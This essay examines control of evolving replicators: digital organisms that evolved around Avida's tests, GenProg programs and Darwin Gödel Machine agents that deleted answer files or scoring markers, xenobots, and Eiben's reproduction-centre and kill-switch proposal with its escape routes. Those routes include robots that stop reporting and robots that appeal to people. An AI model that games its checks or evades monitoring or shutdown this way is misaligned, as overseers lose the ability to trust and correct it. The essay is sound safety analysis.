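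Repeated tests also change which variants do best. Suppose a variant performs the task with probability p and its extra speed is proportional to p. If a deleted variant's gain counts as zero, the average gain per new variant after k tests is proportional to p(1 − p)^k, which is greatest when p = 1/(k + 1). With one test, the best variant performs the task half the time. With nine tests, it performs the task a tenth of the time, has a 39% chance of passing them all, and has an average gain about six and a half times smaller. Nine tests would slow the rise in replication rates without stopping it. This estimate is optimistic over many generations, because a variant with a higher p that passes by luck will outgrow the others.

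Testing every newborn, including exact copies, would be much more effective. Suppose that always performing the task would make an organism 1 + b times as fast. In the time an ordinary organism produces one offspring, the variant produces 1 + bp, of which a fraction (1 − p)^k survive the tests. It spreads only if

(1 + bp)(1 − p)^k > 1

When b is no greater than the number of tests, k, a variant with any p above zero cannot spread. For example, if performing the task quadruples an organism's speed (b = 3), testing every newborn three times is enough to stop the variant from spreading. With only one test, a variant that performs the task a third of the time produces two offspring for every one its rivals produce. It loses a third of those offspring to the test but still grows 33% faster per generation than its rivals.

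These calculations assume that the tests are independent. Repeating Ofria's original test a thousand times would not have helped, because the inputs, and therefore the result, would have been the same each time.

### Tracking lineages in the live population

Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and deleting, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. An organism's behaviour in a separate test no longer mattered. It could still perform the task unpredictably, but Avida could measure any resulting increase in its replication rate within the population.

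Comparing an organism with its ancestors also guards against slow drift, which a comparison with its parent alone can miss. If Avida could not detect differences of 1% or less, each generation could be 1% faster than the last, and after 100 generations the organisms would be 2.7 times as fast without any of them failing the test.

Lehman and colleagues call this fix successful, but in 2005 Ofria told Discover that he could control anything in Avida "except I can't get them to stop adapting". He may have found the fix later, or the magazine may have left it out.

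The method has a drawback outside software, because an organism must enter the population before anyone can measure it there. Avida records every birth and can delete an organism instantly. Doing the same with robots would require tracking which robot descended from which and having a reliable way to shut down robots already at work.

### How robots differ from Avida's organisms

A generation in Avida typically takes a few seconds, according to *The Roles of Standing Genetic Variation and Evolutionary History*. If it takes five seconds, a lineage can pass through 8,640 generations in the roughly 12 hours that Eiben allows for building one robot. Avida also runs many organisms at once, so it produces far more mutants that might get past a test than a robot facility would. A facility that built 12 robots a day would make fewer than 4,400 in a year.

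Robots are also slower to test. If each trial took half an hour, the 44 trials needed to catch a variant that misbehaves 10% of the time would take 22 hours, nearly twice as long as building the robot. The advantage of slow reproduction would shrink if most of the evolution happened in a simulator, as in ARE, and the same safety test ran there. Evolution could then have thousands of chances to produce a variant that passes the test before anyone built a robot.

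Eiben and colleagues propose screening newborn robots before release, and Ofria's experience suggests that the screening conditions should vary. A robot could respond to the lighting or floor of a test area, much as the organisms responded to their inputs. No one has reported this in a population of robots, but the few populations that researchers have evolved in hardware were too small and short-lived to show whether it would happen.

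Avida did contain its organisms while the test was failing. The microbiologist Richard Lenski, who uses the platform, told Discover that it acts as its own quarantine because the organisms can run only in its special computer language. "They may be nasty predators from Mars, but they'd drop dead here," he said. Ofria still expected harmful computer viruses to evolve in a similar way one day.

### Programs that changed the test

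GenProg, a system that uses evolution to repair faulty software, produced programs that interfered with the scoring. Its user writes tests, and programs that pass more of them have more offspring. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.

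In another experiment, programs scored better the closer their output came to the correct answers, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, so the scoring program had nothing to compare the output with and gave every program full marks.

The empty list passed because the test was incomplete, and a check that the output contained every input number would have rejected it. Storing the deleted files where programs could read but not change them would have prevented that exploit, whereas a stricter comparison would still have depended on files that any program could delete. A limit on processor use also failed, because GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used no processor time. Lehman and colleagues report that the researchers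 eventually got working repairs in all these cases by changing the score or forbidding certain actions.

Deleting the files raised every program's score, so the program that did it gained no advantage over its rivals. One program that happened to delete them was therefore enough to disable the scoring, without selection having to favour the deletion.

### Evolved AI agents

Similar failures have appeared in AI agents that evolve by editing their own code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with one programming agent built around a fixed language model. Agents rewrite parts of their own software, a benchmark scores the new versions, and an archive keeps those that can still edit code. Higher-scoring agents are more likely to become parents. Over 80 rounds, the share of problems solved on one benchmark rose from 20% to 50%.

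In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to evolve agents that would stop making up results from software tools they had not used. The agent's software added hidden markers to its records whenever it used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's text, the model had faked a tool's output. One evolved agent got a perfect score after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the code that added the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the check could not detect faked output. Another agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by actually making up fewer results.

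The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, which made this kind of exploit less common. It still happened because the check relied on markers that the agents could edit. The researchers could discover it because they kept a record of every change to the code.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, lets agents change how they produce new versions of themselves. In the main experiments, however, agents cannot change how the system scores them or chooses parents. The researchers also withhold the final test problems from the agents. They acknowledge that this prevents direct leaks of the test but does not stop agents from exploiting the score used during evolution.

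*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) replaces the AI models that do the scoring as evolution proceeds. A new scoring model has to do better than the old one on examples with known answers. In some experiments it also gets credit for rejecting work that the old model accepted. This makes it harder for agents to keep exploiting one model's mistakes, but each model stays fixed until it is replaced, so ways of exploiting its weaknesses can still spread.

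Selection can spread an exploit widely. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports that in the worst run of a scheduling task, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a safeguard in which a separate AI agent reads each successful program and bars any it suspects of cheating from becoming parents. Reading the code can reveal an exploit that does not appear in a particular test, but a program can still have offspring if the agent misses its exploit.

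In another task from the comparison of search strategies, programs had to plan low-cost routes for sending data through a network. The simulator calculated the cost from figures in the submitted plan instead of from the network itself, so some plans appeared to cost a fraction of what they really did. Running them again gave the same wrong cost every time, and the researchers could catch the error only by comparing each plan with the real network.

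## Living robots that assembled copies of themselves

Avida's organisms could copy themselves only inside a computer. In 2021 researchers in Vermont and Massachusetts reported that clusters of living frog cells had copied themselves in a dish by pushing loose cells together into new clusters. The researchers used evolution only in a simulator, to find a body shape that kept the copying going for longer.

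### Evolved in a simulator and carved by hand

The clusters belong to a family of tiny machines called xenobots, named after the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*. *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2020) described the first ones. An evolutionary program combined blocks of passive skin with blocks of contracting heart muscle and scored each design on how far it moved in ten simulated seconds. A second program rejected designs that nobody could build, such as those with notches narrower than a tenth of a millimetre, which living tissue closes up. The team built some of the remaining designs from frog embryo cells, trimming each clump to shape with forceps and a hot wire.

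The first evolved designs bounded across simulated dry land, completely off the ground for almost half of each stride. Real xenobots could not do this. The researchers added water to the simulation and randomised the timing of the muscles, and the next designs touched the ground 93% of the time. Six xenobots built to one of these designs moved in the direction the simulator had predicted. When turned upside down, they covered much less distance, as the simulated design did, so their movement depended on the evolved shape.

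The xenobots kept the ordinary frog genome and lived for days or weeks on energy stored in their cells. Kriegman and colleagues called this limited lifespan a safety feature and mentioned reproduction only as something future designers might add. Less than two years later, the same team reported that xenobots made of unmodified frog cells could already reproduce.

### Piles of cells that started to swim

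According to BBC Science Focus' *An AI created robots out of living tissue*, Douglas Blackiston of Tufts University had seen earlier xenobots push dye particles and glass beads around. After the team made xenobots that swam, it gave them loose frog cells, which the xenobots pushed into piles. Frog cells are sticky, so the piles held together, and after a few days the piles grew cilia, the tiny beating hairs that xenobots swim with. Blackiston noticed that a couple of the piles had started to move.

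Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues tested this systematically in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021). "Kinematic" means that the parents make copies by moving material together, whereas animals and plants reproduce through growth. The first parents were plain spheres of about 3,000 cells. Cells from the top of a young frog embryo form such spheres without human design and grow cilia within days.

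The researchers put 12 adult spheres among about 60,000 loose cells in a dish 60 mm wide and left them for 20 hours. They switched off the microscope lights because heat from the lights caused currents that might have moved the cells. As the spheres swam, they pushed some cells into piles, and piles of at least 50 cells could develop into swimming offspring over about five days. The researchers moved the offspring to a clean dish to mature, then put the 12 largest among fresh loose cells for the next round.

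Spheres produced one generation of offspring in four trials and two generations in a fifth. Offspring became smaller and fewer with each generation, until they were too small to swim. As a control, the researchers watched loose cells without parent spheres, and no offspring formed at any cell density they tried. This rules out the explanation that the cells drifted together on their own.

### A search for more generations

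The team then turned to evolution to make the copying last. GOLEM and the Cambridge system had selected robots for how far or how fast they moved, but this program selected directly for replication. It started with 16 random body shapes and put nine copies of each in a simulated dish of loose cells. After three simulated seconds it removed the parents and the small piles, turned any large piles into offspring, topped up the loose cells and let the offspring try. When no pile was large enough, it gave the original shape a score:

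score = g + s/p

Here, g is the number of generations completed, s is the size of the largest pile in the final round, and p is the size a pile needs to become an offspring. A shape that completed two generations and then built a pile half the necessary size would score 2.5. The fraction s/p let evolution improve shapes that could not yet replicate. One successful lineage began with a shape whose piles reached only 74% of the necessary size.

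The search often produced a lopsided C with one narrow mouth. The shape caught loose cells and gathered them into a pile. In the University of Vermont's *Team builds first living robots* (2021), Kriegman says no human engineer would have come up with it, asking, "Why one tiny mouth? Why not five?" The team carved C-shaped parents from frog tissue and repeated the experiment.

| Parents | Loose cells per square millimetre | Generations of offspring in each trial |
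|---|---|---|
| Spheres | 25 to 150 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 |
| C-shapes | 61 to 91 | 2, 3, 4 |
| None | Several densities | 0 |

The C-shape trial that reached two generations might have gone further if a fungal infection hadn't ended it. The average rose from 1.2 generations with spheres to 3 with C-shapes, a statistically significant increase but one based on only eight trials. The C-shaped parents also built larger offspring, and across the eight trials, the larger the first offspring were, the longer the copying lasted. By contrast, tripling the density of loose cells hardly changed the size of the spheres' offspring.

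### What the offspring inherited

The C-shaped parents had spherical offspring because, as Kriegman explains in Dezeen's *Living robots evolve to procreate in “astounding” scientific breakthrough*, unmodified frog cells naturally form spheres when they touch. The evolved shape therefore lasted only one generation, but it probably helped later generations by giving them larger ancestors.

The offspring did not inherit their parents' genes either. They consisted entirely of the loose cells, which the researchers had pooled from 30 embryos, while each parent came from a single embryo. A mutation in a parent's cells could not pass to its offspring. An offspring also had no single identifiable parent, because a group of 12 xenobots pushed the cells around.

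The researchers selected the 12 largest offspring for each new round. A larger parent may well build a larger pile, which would be a weak kind of inheritance. But the spheres' offspring shrank every generation despite this selection, and nothing suggests that useful differences between xenobots lasted or built up over time.

Replication happened only among the living clusters and evolution only among the digital designs, each of which was a small neural network that specified a shape. The subheading of Nautilus' *The Uncanny Valley of Xenobots* (2022) combines the two in its claim that xenobots can "replicate and evolve".

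Von Neumann's theoretical self-reproducing machine read a description of itself from a tape and passed a copy of the tape to its offspring. Josh Bongard of the University of Vermont, a member of the team, argues in *Biological Robots* (Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, 2022) that xenobots have no separate tape, because their shape determines how they move and whether they help to build copies. "The shape is the tape," he writes. The analogy fits how a xenobot builds, but it fits poorly with how one might evolve, because a C-shaped xenobot does not copy its shape the way von Neumann's machine copied its tape. Kriegman told Dezeen that future work would change how the cells stick together, so that parents could shape their offspring. If differences in shape were then passed down reliably, xenobots would have one of the main requirements for evolution that they now lack.

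### New behaviour from unmodified cells

Selection had favoured the unexpected behaviour in the experiments with evolved circuits and digital organisms, but the first xenobot spheres replicated without any selection for it. Some developmental biologists objected that these spheres were just pieces of embryo called animal caps, under a more exciting name. Blackiston agrees that the simplest xenobots are animal caps, and that biologists had known for decades that cilia make animal caps move. If so, people can study a tissue for decades and still miss that it can assemble copies of itself.

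Later work found more such changes. Pai, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality*, compared gene activity in spherical xenobots and in frog embryos of the same age. Excluding those typical of skin, at least 537 gene transcripts were more active in the xenobots. Some of these were related to sensing sound, and the xenobots changed how they moved when the researchers played vibrations to them, while the embryos did not. Gene activity also varied more between xenobot samples than between embryo samples for 96% of the genes compared, though there were only three pooled samples of each. Cells with an unaltered genome can therefore still behave in unfamiliar ways. But kinematic replication would not pass these changes on, because every offspring starts from fresh embryo cells.

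In 2026 Haleh Fotowat and colleagues at Harvard's Wyss Institute reported "neurobots", which also contain nerve cells. The researchers implanted nerve-cell precursors by hand, and the cells connected themselves into working networks. No two networks were alike, probably because the implanting varied, according to Advanced Science News' *Scientists build living ‘neurobots’ that grow their own neural networks*. Michael Levin of Tufts, who worked on both xenobots and neurobots, wonders in SciTechDaily whether neurobots would develop light-sensing cells if they lived longer. A longer life would remove one of the limits the team had counted as a safety feature.

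Living robots can be made from human cells as well as frog embryo cells. Gumuskaya, Davey and colleagues (2025), in *The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots*, followed small moving clusters of adult human airway cells from formation to death.

### Arguments about risk and regulation

News of living robots that copied themselves revived the fear of "grey goo", a 1986 thought experiment by the engineer Eric Drexler in which tiny machines replicate until they have turned everything around them into more machines. The Conversation's *Will self-replicating xenobots cure diseases* says that existing xenobots are safe enough to study but that future ones might not be. Weapons treaties already ban hostile uses. The rules for civilian use are less clear, partly because the work combines biology, robotics and AI. The article suggests learning from a 2017 report by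 the US national academies on human gene editing, which would allow heritable changes only for compelling medical reasons and under strict oversight. That report did not consider new organisms that perpetuate themselves.

Bongard replied through the University of Vermont that xenobots "are not what keep me awake at night", and that the real risks are pandemics, pollution and climate change. The university described the xenobots as contained in a laboratory, easy to extinguish and vetted by ethics experts. Bongard also argued that people have a duty to learn how to control replication, and that xenobots are an ideal system for studying it. In Popular Science's *These tiny living robots could help science eavesdrop on cellular gossip*, he accepts that rules may eventually be necessary to ensure that people treat xenobots ethically.

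His colleagues replied in a 2022 paper (Blackiston et al.). Levin considers xenobots much easier to contain than engineered bacteria and viruses, because they survive only in particular conditions, decay quickly and depend on people to make them. He adds that abandoning the research would also have a downside, because the work might help patients with injuries, birth defects or cancer. Blackiston calls the replication a "fragile process" that works only when the investigator carefully balances several conditions. Kriegman regards the carbon footprint of the simulations as arguably the most pressing ethical concern, and points out that xenobots cannot yet solve any practical problem.

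These replies are convincing for the xenobots of 2021 but less so for future ones, because the team wants to remove several of the limits it cites. For example, it hopes to collect microplastics by sending xenobots into waterways, where they would not be confined to a dish.

### Withholding the cells

The strictest limit on replication was the supply of loose cells. To prepare them, a person cut tissue from frog embryos, soaked it in a solution without calcium or magnesium, peeled off the outer layer and stirred the rest until it fell apart. The 60,000 cells in a dish were enough for 20 spheres as large as the parents. About 20 embryos yield that many cells, so a person could have made just as many spheres directly, and the xenobots saved only the work of assembly.

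Kriegman and colleagues note that withholding further loose cells disrupts xenobot reproduction. This makes xenobots a small physical example of the control that Eiben and colleagues propose, in which people hold back an ingredient that robots need to reproduce. Robots made of conventional parts can have the same dependence. In *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a person steered a modular robot to spare modules that became its copy, though nobody has yet tested whether the copy can reproduce. The xenobot trials, however, ended while people were still providing cells, because the offspring became too small or caught an infection. Since xenobots are short-lived and their offspring shrink, the copying would soon have stopped even without people withholding cells.

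This control would be harder to maintain if the replicators were useful. The team simulated xenobots that repaired electrical circuits by bumping into loose wires while also making copies of themselves. The number of lamps they switched on grew with the square of time, but only because the simulator kept replacing the loose cells. Kriegman and colleagues note that a real system would also need a supply that grows faster and faster, and they count a female frog's ability to lay thousands of eggs a day as an advantage. Anyone who wanted such growth would have a reason to make loose cells plentiful.

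Nobody has tested whether withholding loose cells would stop xenobots that had been selected to do without them. The living xenobots had no heritable variation for selection to act on, and the simulator gave every shape a fresh supply of cells each round, so designs that needed fewer had no advantage. A real test would use replicators that can evolve, reduce the supply of an ingredient they need over many generations, and check whether any lineage kept copying itself.

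In one of the team's simulations, clutter on the floor of the dish kept spheres from moving enough to replicate. Evolution then produced shapes that stood above the clutter and could still gather cells into piles. Loose cells should be harder to do without than a clear floor, because the offspring are made of them. However, in 2020 Kriegman and colleagues suggested that future xenobots might reproduce as some flatworms do, by splitting in two and regrowing the missing parts. Such xenobots would need food to regrow, but no loose cells from a laboratory.

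## The proposal to confine robot reproduction to one centre with a kill switch

Eiben wants evolving robots to be unable to copy themselves, unlike xenobots, which can do so in any dish where people supply loose cells. One facility would produce all the robots' offspring, and people could switch it off. Eiben and three colleagues made the fullest case for this in their 2021 paper on the ethics of robot evolution. The four work in computer science, ecology, philosophy and law. They had no evolving population of robots to test the proposal on, so they relied on argument and on comparisons with animals and other technologies.

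### From a kill switch to a reproduction centre

The idea predates the machines it would control. Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012), in *Embodied artificial evolution*, warned of "runaway evolution", meaning uncontrolled population growth, perhaps with new and unwanted features. They first suggested running such experiments in sealed facilities, as laboratories do with dangerous germs. But that would rule out some intended uses, such as robot companions, organisms that eat waste and tiny medical robots inside a patient's body. For these they wanted a kill switch so that human supervisors could shut the system down. They pointed to synthetic biology, where researchers were already working on genes that make an engineered cell kill itself.

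The same paper described a separate "freeze switch", which would stop further evolution once the robots had the properties people wanted but leave the robots running. The kill switch in the 2021 proposal serves the same purpose as the 2012 freeze switch, since it halts reproduction but leaves existing robots running. Calling it a "kill switch" is misleading because people could easily assume it turns robots off.

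Eiben's view of where robots should be born became stricter over the same period. *Triangle of Life* (Eiben et al., 2013) still listed self-assembly, in which independent robot modules join up by themselves, as one possible form of birth. In *Real-World Robot Evolution* (2021), he rejected self-assembly, as the Robot Baby Project had, because it could let robots reproduce where nobody could stop them. He described the single centre as a choice made for ethical and safety reasons as well as practical ones.

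### Multiplication, maladaptation and domination

Eiben and colleagues name three risks, one of which, multiplication, comes from reproduction. Robots could evolve to reproduce quickly and use up the space, energy or raw materials around them, as locusts strip a region of its crops. Even robots with the intelligence of ants or wasps could do significant harm if there were enough of them and they worked together, though no single one need be dangerous. The risk therefore doesn't depend on superintelligence, which Eiben and colleagues note many people find implausible.

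Maladaptation comes from selecting robots only for how well they do a task, which can lead them to evolve harmful ways of doing it. Robots might dismantle houses for the stones or cut up car tyres for the rubber. In the worst case, they could injure people who got in their way.

Domination would arise as a side effect, without selection ever rewarding it. Robots might come to surpass people intellectually or physically, or be more stable, and people might let them arrange more and more of life. The paper compares this to a parent who understands a situation better than a child does and limits where the child may go. Nobody would get hurt, but people would lose some autonomy.

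The strength of the evidence for these risks varies widely. Maladaptation has many precedents in software, such as Feldt's aircraft brake and Krcah's pole creature. Multiplication has a partial precedent in Ofria's digital organisms, which evolved to replicate faster despite his efforts to stop them, but unlike robots they needed only memory and processor time. Domination has no precedent among evolved robots, and the analogy of parent and child doesn't explain how a population of robots would come to dominate.

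All three risks also change as the robots evolve. A safety assessment of today's robots is of little use for judging their descendants, so Eiben and colleagues want people to assess the robots evolution could produce as well as those it has already produced.

### Checks before a robot leaves the centre

A reproduction centre gives people two chances to stop a dangerous design, by inspecting the genotype and by screening the newborn robot. No existing version of either check tests for safety.

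The two checks catch more dangerous designs together if they don't both miss the same ones. Suppose that a centre considers 1,500 designs a year, that 1% of them are dangerous, and that each check on its own would catch 80% of the dangerous designs. If the checks fail independently, only 4% of the 15 dangerous designs pass both, and the centre releases one about every 20 months. If the second check misses everything the first one missed, the centre releases three a year. This could happen if the genotype check simulates the same dry floor on which the centre tests its newborns, because a robot that is dangerous only on wet ground would pass both.

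The centre can also log every genotype and keep a complete family tree. If one robot turned out to be dangerous, people could look up its parents, siblings and offspring and recall those first.

### What the kill switch stops

If a centre builds four robots a day and each one works for exactly 90 days, the population levels off after 90 days at 4 × 90 = 360, because from then on four robots wear out each day as four new ones arrive. The centre builds four a day however many robots are at work, so the population cannot grow exponentially. If those 360 robots could copy themselves, and each made one copy every 30 days without any wearing out, there would be about 1.5 million after 360 days, whereas the centre would have built 1,440 in that time.

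Suppose someone now uses the kill switch. Robots keep wearing out at four a day, so 180 are left after 45 days and the last one stops on day 90. Over that time they do about 16,200 robot-days of work, as much as the full population does in 45 days. If the robots are damaging something, the damage continues at a falling rate.

The 90-day limit also depends on all the robots having the same lifespan. If each robot instead had the same chance of failing every day, the population would take much longer to disappear, even if the average lifespan were still 90 days.

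| Days after the switch | Robots left if each lasts exactly 90 days | Robots left, on average, if they fail at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 360 |
| 30 | 240 | 258 |
| 45 | 180 | 218 |
| 90 | 0 | 132 |
| 180 | 0 | 49 |
| 365 | 0 | 6 |

On average, the last of these robots would keep going for about 19 months.

Even with a daily limit on production, the population could grow, because its size equals the number of robots built per day multiplied by their average working life. If robots that worked longer also had more offspring, selection would favour durable robots. At a centre building four robots a day, doubling the average working life from 90 to 180 days would increase the population from 360 to 720.

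Shutting down the centre would not stop robots already built, as Ellery and Eiben acknowledged in their 2019 account of EvoSphere. Eiben told Emil Rijcken in an interview that existing robots "may not drop down 'dead' immediately" but would at least have no more offspring.

Shutdown therefore needs a separate mechanism. Nitschke and Eiben describe a proposed robot factory, AutoFac, that would score each generation of robots, then decommission them and recycle their parts for the next. The recycling is meant to save materials, but the process could also serve as a shutdown mechanism, because it would end the operation of every robot the factory could retrieve. Cutting the power to charging stations would also soon stop the robots that depended on them, but not robots with solar panels.

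A remote cut-off in the robot's power supply would be more direct, but it would have to work independently of the evolved controller. If the controller handled the command, a mutation could break the response, and each use of the command on part of the population would select for robots that ignored it. Engineers could avoid this by putting the cut-off in a ready-made part that the genotype cannot change. ARE's head organ, which held the battery in every robot, would have been an obvious place.

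### Evolution in existing bodies

Nitschke and Eiben write that shutting down the centre effectively shuts down evolution. This is true of bodies, but controllers are software and can evolve without a factory. In 2012 Eiben and colleagues reviewed several designs in which controllers evolve this way. In one, a new controller replaces the old one in an existing robot. In another, the robots score, select and reproduce controllers among themselves.

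A population like this could still evolve a great deal after someone used the switch. Eiben roughly estimates that installing a controller takes ten seconds and testing it takes a minute, so a robot that did nothing else could try more than 1,200 a day. In the example with fixed lifespans, the remaining robots could test about 20 million controllers before the last one wore out.

To stop evolution completely, people would also have to prevent robots from passing controllers to one another. They could do this by designing the hardware so that only the centre can install a controller. The robots would then lose a quick way of adapting to new conditions, which is one of the main reasons for evolving them.

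### Prediction and built-in values

Eiben and colleagues propose two further controls, both taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on superintelligence. One is a prediction system, or "crystal ball", that would use detailed records from the robots to simulate where evolution was heading. They concede that such predictions are not currently possible, partly for lack of data and computing power. There may also be fundamental limits on predicting how evolving robots will interact in a changing and partly unknown environment.

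The delay after the kill switch makes this harder. To have no robots at work by a certain date, people in the example would have to use the switch 90 days earlier. A forecast made only a month before a harmful trait appeared would still be useful for tightening the checks at the centre, but it would come too late for the switch.

The other control is value loading, or building in properties that keep robots from pursuing dangerous goals. For instance, designers might try to make robots that do not "want" to reproduce outside the centre. Evolution may change any of these properties that are open to change, so the proposal includes checking every newborn for the intended values. It also calls for new technology that combines fixed values with adaptable bodies and behaviour.

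Central production would let the centre install the same unalterable module in every robot after the genotypes had mixed and mutated. But a module can block only the actions it can detect. Ecarlat's robot arm grasped a box without being able to open its gripper, so a module that prohibited opening the gripper would not have prevented the grasp.

### Reproduction outside the centre

Eiben and colleagues expect robots to evolve ways around these controls, so people would have to keep revising the controls, as in an arms race between two species. They describe three escape routes. In one, the "Jurassic Park scenario", robots find a way to reproduce outside the centre, like the dinosaurs in the story that breed when they were not supposed to. Eiben and colleagues consider this conceivable but very unlikely.

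They are clearly right about robots like ARE's. A birth outside the centre would require a printer, a supply of plastic, motors, a battery, a processor and something to assemble the robot. ARE's fabricator had all of these, with people loading the parts, and still failed nearly half the time. The 2012 paper called the self-replication of parts such as motors, gears and microelectronics an unsolved problem. Selection would also have little effect, because a robot that could print a body but not fit a motor to it would have no more offspring than any other.

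Reproduction outside the centre is more plausible for robots made of modules that connect by themselves. Such robots could take modules from worn-out ones and join them into something new, much as Molecubes built copies from spare cubes. The supply of modules would limit their numbers. For example, 360 robots with six modules each would have 2,160 modules, enough for 720 robots of three modules each but not for unlimited growth. Evolution could still continue after the centre had closed, which supports Eiben's decision to exclude self-assembly.

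People could also make the robots outside a centre, since anyone with a copy of a genotype, a suitable printer and a stock of parts could build one. Eiben and colleagues allow for "a single or a few" centres, and each additional centre needs its own switch and someone willing to use it. No single switch could stop reproduction in the evolutionary system that Eiben's group looked forward to in 2012, which would link home fabricators and have billions of users.

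### Robots that stop reporting

A more realistic escape route, according to the paper, is that robots would stop sharing their data. A robot would need no new printed parts, processors or batteries to do this, because a change in its controller could be enough. Reporting uses power, and people might remove a robot based on its records, so selection could favour robots that reported less.

The recorder that Eiben and colleagues want in every robot would only partly solve this, as they acknowledge. Eiben told Rijcken that such a device could in principle log everything. But 360 robots working around the clock would produce 8,640 hours of records a day, far more than people could check without software. The recorder in a missing robot is also of no use until someone finds the robot.

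A reproduction centre could select for reporting by refusing to use a robot's genotype until someone had read the robot's recorder and found the record complete. Robots that did not report would then have no offspring, though they could still do harm for the rest of their working lives.

### People who do not want to use the switch

The remaining way robots could escape control is through people's feelings for them. Robots might evolve big eyes, appealing sounds or ways of moving that people like. Someone might then give a robot extra energy, let it reproduce, or refuse to use the kill switch on its whole population. Eiben and colleagues explain that human emotions evolved for dealing with other people and familiar animals, and may not be suited to machines.

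Robots could evolve appealing features that make people reluctant to use the kill switch. The material limits on robot reproduction would not prevent this, and the robots would not need to understand people. Where people help choose the parents, even a slight preference for likeable robots could build up over many generations. People would rarely use the kill switch, so selection would have few chances to act on their reluctance to use it. Appealing features would first have to spread through everyday choices about which robots to repair, recharge or breed, and only later make the switch harder to use.

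The 2021 paper offers no remedy. Operators could agree in advance when to use the switch, for example if more than a certain number of robots went missing, and give the decision to people who do not work with the robots. Besides affection, money could also make people hesitate, since a company whose evolved robots were cleaning up a reactor would lose money if it stopped replacing them. Domination, as Eiben and colleagues describe it, would make the switch useless in much the same way, because everything at the centre would still work but nobody would want to shut the centre down.

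### Who would be responsible

If an evolved robot injures someone, there may be no engineer who designed the feature that caused the injury. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when someone ought to answer for a serious risk but it is unclear who. Eiben and colleagues hope to close this gap with a theory that two philosophers at Delft University of Technology developed mainly for autonomous weapons.

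Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that a person can take part in a process without controlling it, for example by pressing a button by reflex whenever a light goes on. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful control. One, the tracking condition, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. The system must also be able to respond properly if those reasons or facts are different. Their example is a program that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the photographs. It gave the right answers but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was tracking the wrong property. One of ARE's robots had a similar fault, because it drove straight only where its castors caught in the gaps between floor tiles.

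The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand what it can do and how it might affect the world. That same person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects. The condition is not met if, for example, programmers know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

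Eiben and colleagues believe that their measures satisfy the tracking condition to a significant extent. People could use the centre to see which robots exist, predict where evolution was heading, and intervene with the switch. They concede that the tracing condition is not yet met, because nobody understands or controls robot evolution well enough. Studying evolving robots might eventually provide that understanding.

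Their verdict on tracking is generous, since it relies partly on a prediction system that they say nobody can build yet. Watching whether robots serve human interests is also different from having robots that respond to those interests. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the human operators as part of the system, so a centre whose operators stop building harmful designs could meet the condition for new robots. The 360 robots already at work would keep operating as before unless people could also shut them down.

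The paper calls it unclear how far the designers of an evolutionary system can be responsible for its effects several generations later, but blame may be easier to assign than this suggests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a driver who is too drunk to control a car but is still responsible for the crash, because the driver chose to drink. Someone who releases evolving robots, knowing that nobody can predict their descendants, is in a similar position. But being able to blame that person for a reckless decision at the start does not satisfy the tracing condition, which is meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent the harm.

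Designers can also make control easier by simplifying a system's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for driverless cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. A walled arena would similarly limit the situations evolving robots can meet, but it would also limit their uses.

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes meaningful human control as a concept that is still relatively vague and contested in law. It also notes that people cannot be expected to effectively supervise systems that act at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. People could examine four new robots a day quite thoroughly, but it would be much harder for them to supervise hundreds of robots acting at once.

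### Whether ending a population could be wrong

Eiben and colleagues also consider whether people might owe something to the robots. They give two reasons for regarding an evolving population as a form of artificial life. The robots reproduce, which Eiben and colleagues call the crucial difference between life and non-life in biology, and the robots are products of evolution as well as human design. People who saw them as alive might feel obligations to them like those they feel to whales, dolphins, dogs and cats. The paper asks whether ending such a population would be switching off a machine or killing a living being, and warns that moral concerns could limit how far people control robot evolution.

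This explains how people might come to feel, but does not show that they would be right. Reproduction is a poor test of moral status. Mules are normally sterile, yet it is wrong to mistreat them. Avida's organisms reproduce and evolve, but few people would object to deleting them. Many philosophers ask instead whether a being can suffer, and we cannot determine that from the fact that a robot evolved.

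The objection also applies differently to the kill switch and to shutdown. The switch prevents births but leaves every existing robot running, so using it is more like letting a breed of animal die out than killing the animals, while shutdown is closer to killing. If individual robots had moral claims, ordinary robot evolution would be a bigger problem than either. The centre in the example loses four worn-out robots a day, Eiben's infancy test removes robots that perform badly, and AutoFac would take apart every robot in every generation.

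Ending a robot population need not be final. People could keep the genotypes and build the robots again, but whatever the robots had learned would be lost unless someone had also saved their controllers.

### Later responses and adoption

Eiben has continued to argue for the proposal. Nitschke and Eiben write that nobody should set up a physically evolving robot system without a fail-safe way of stopping it. They accept that there may be other ways to guarantee safety but recommend central reproduction. In December 2022 Eiben and colleagues reported that their group in Amsterdam was working on the first prototype of an EvoSphere.

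Projects have adopted the centre more readily than the other measures. The Robot Baby Project chose a single production centre partly for safety. ARE also had one, but its engineers had almost no other way to build their robots. The project's hardware paper describes no other safeguard on reproduction.

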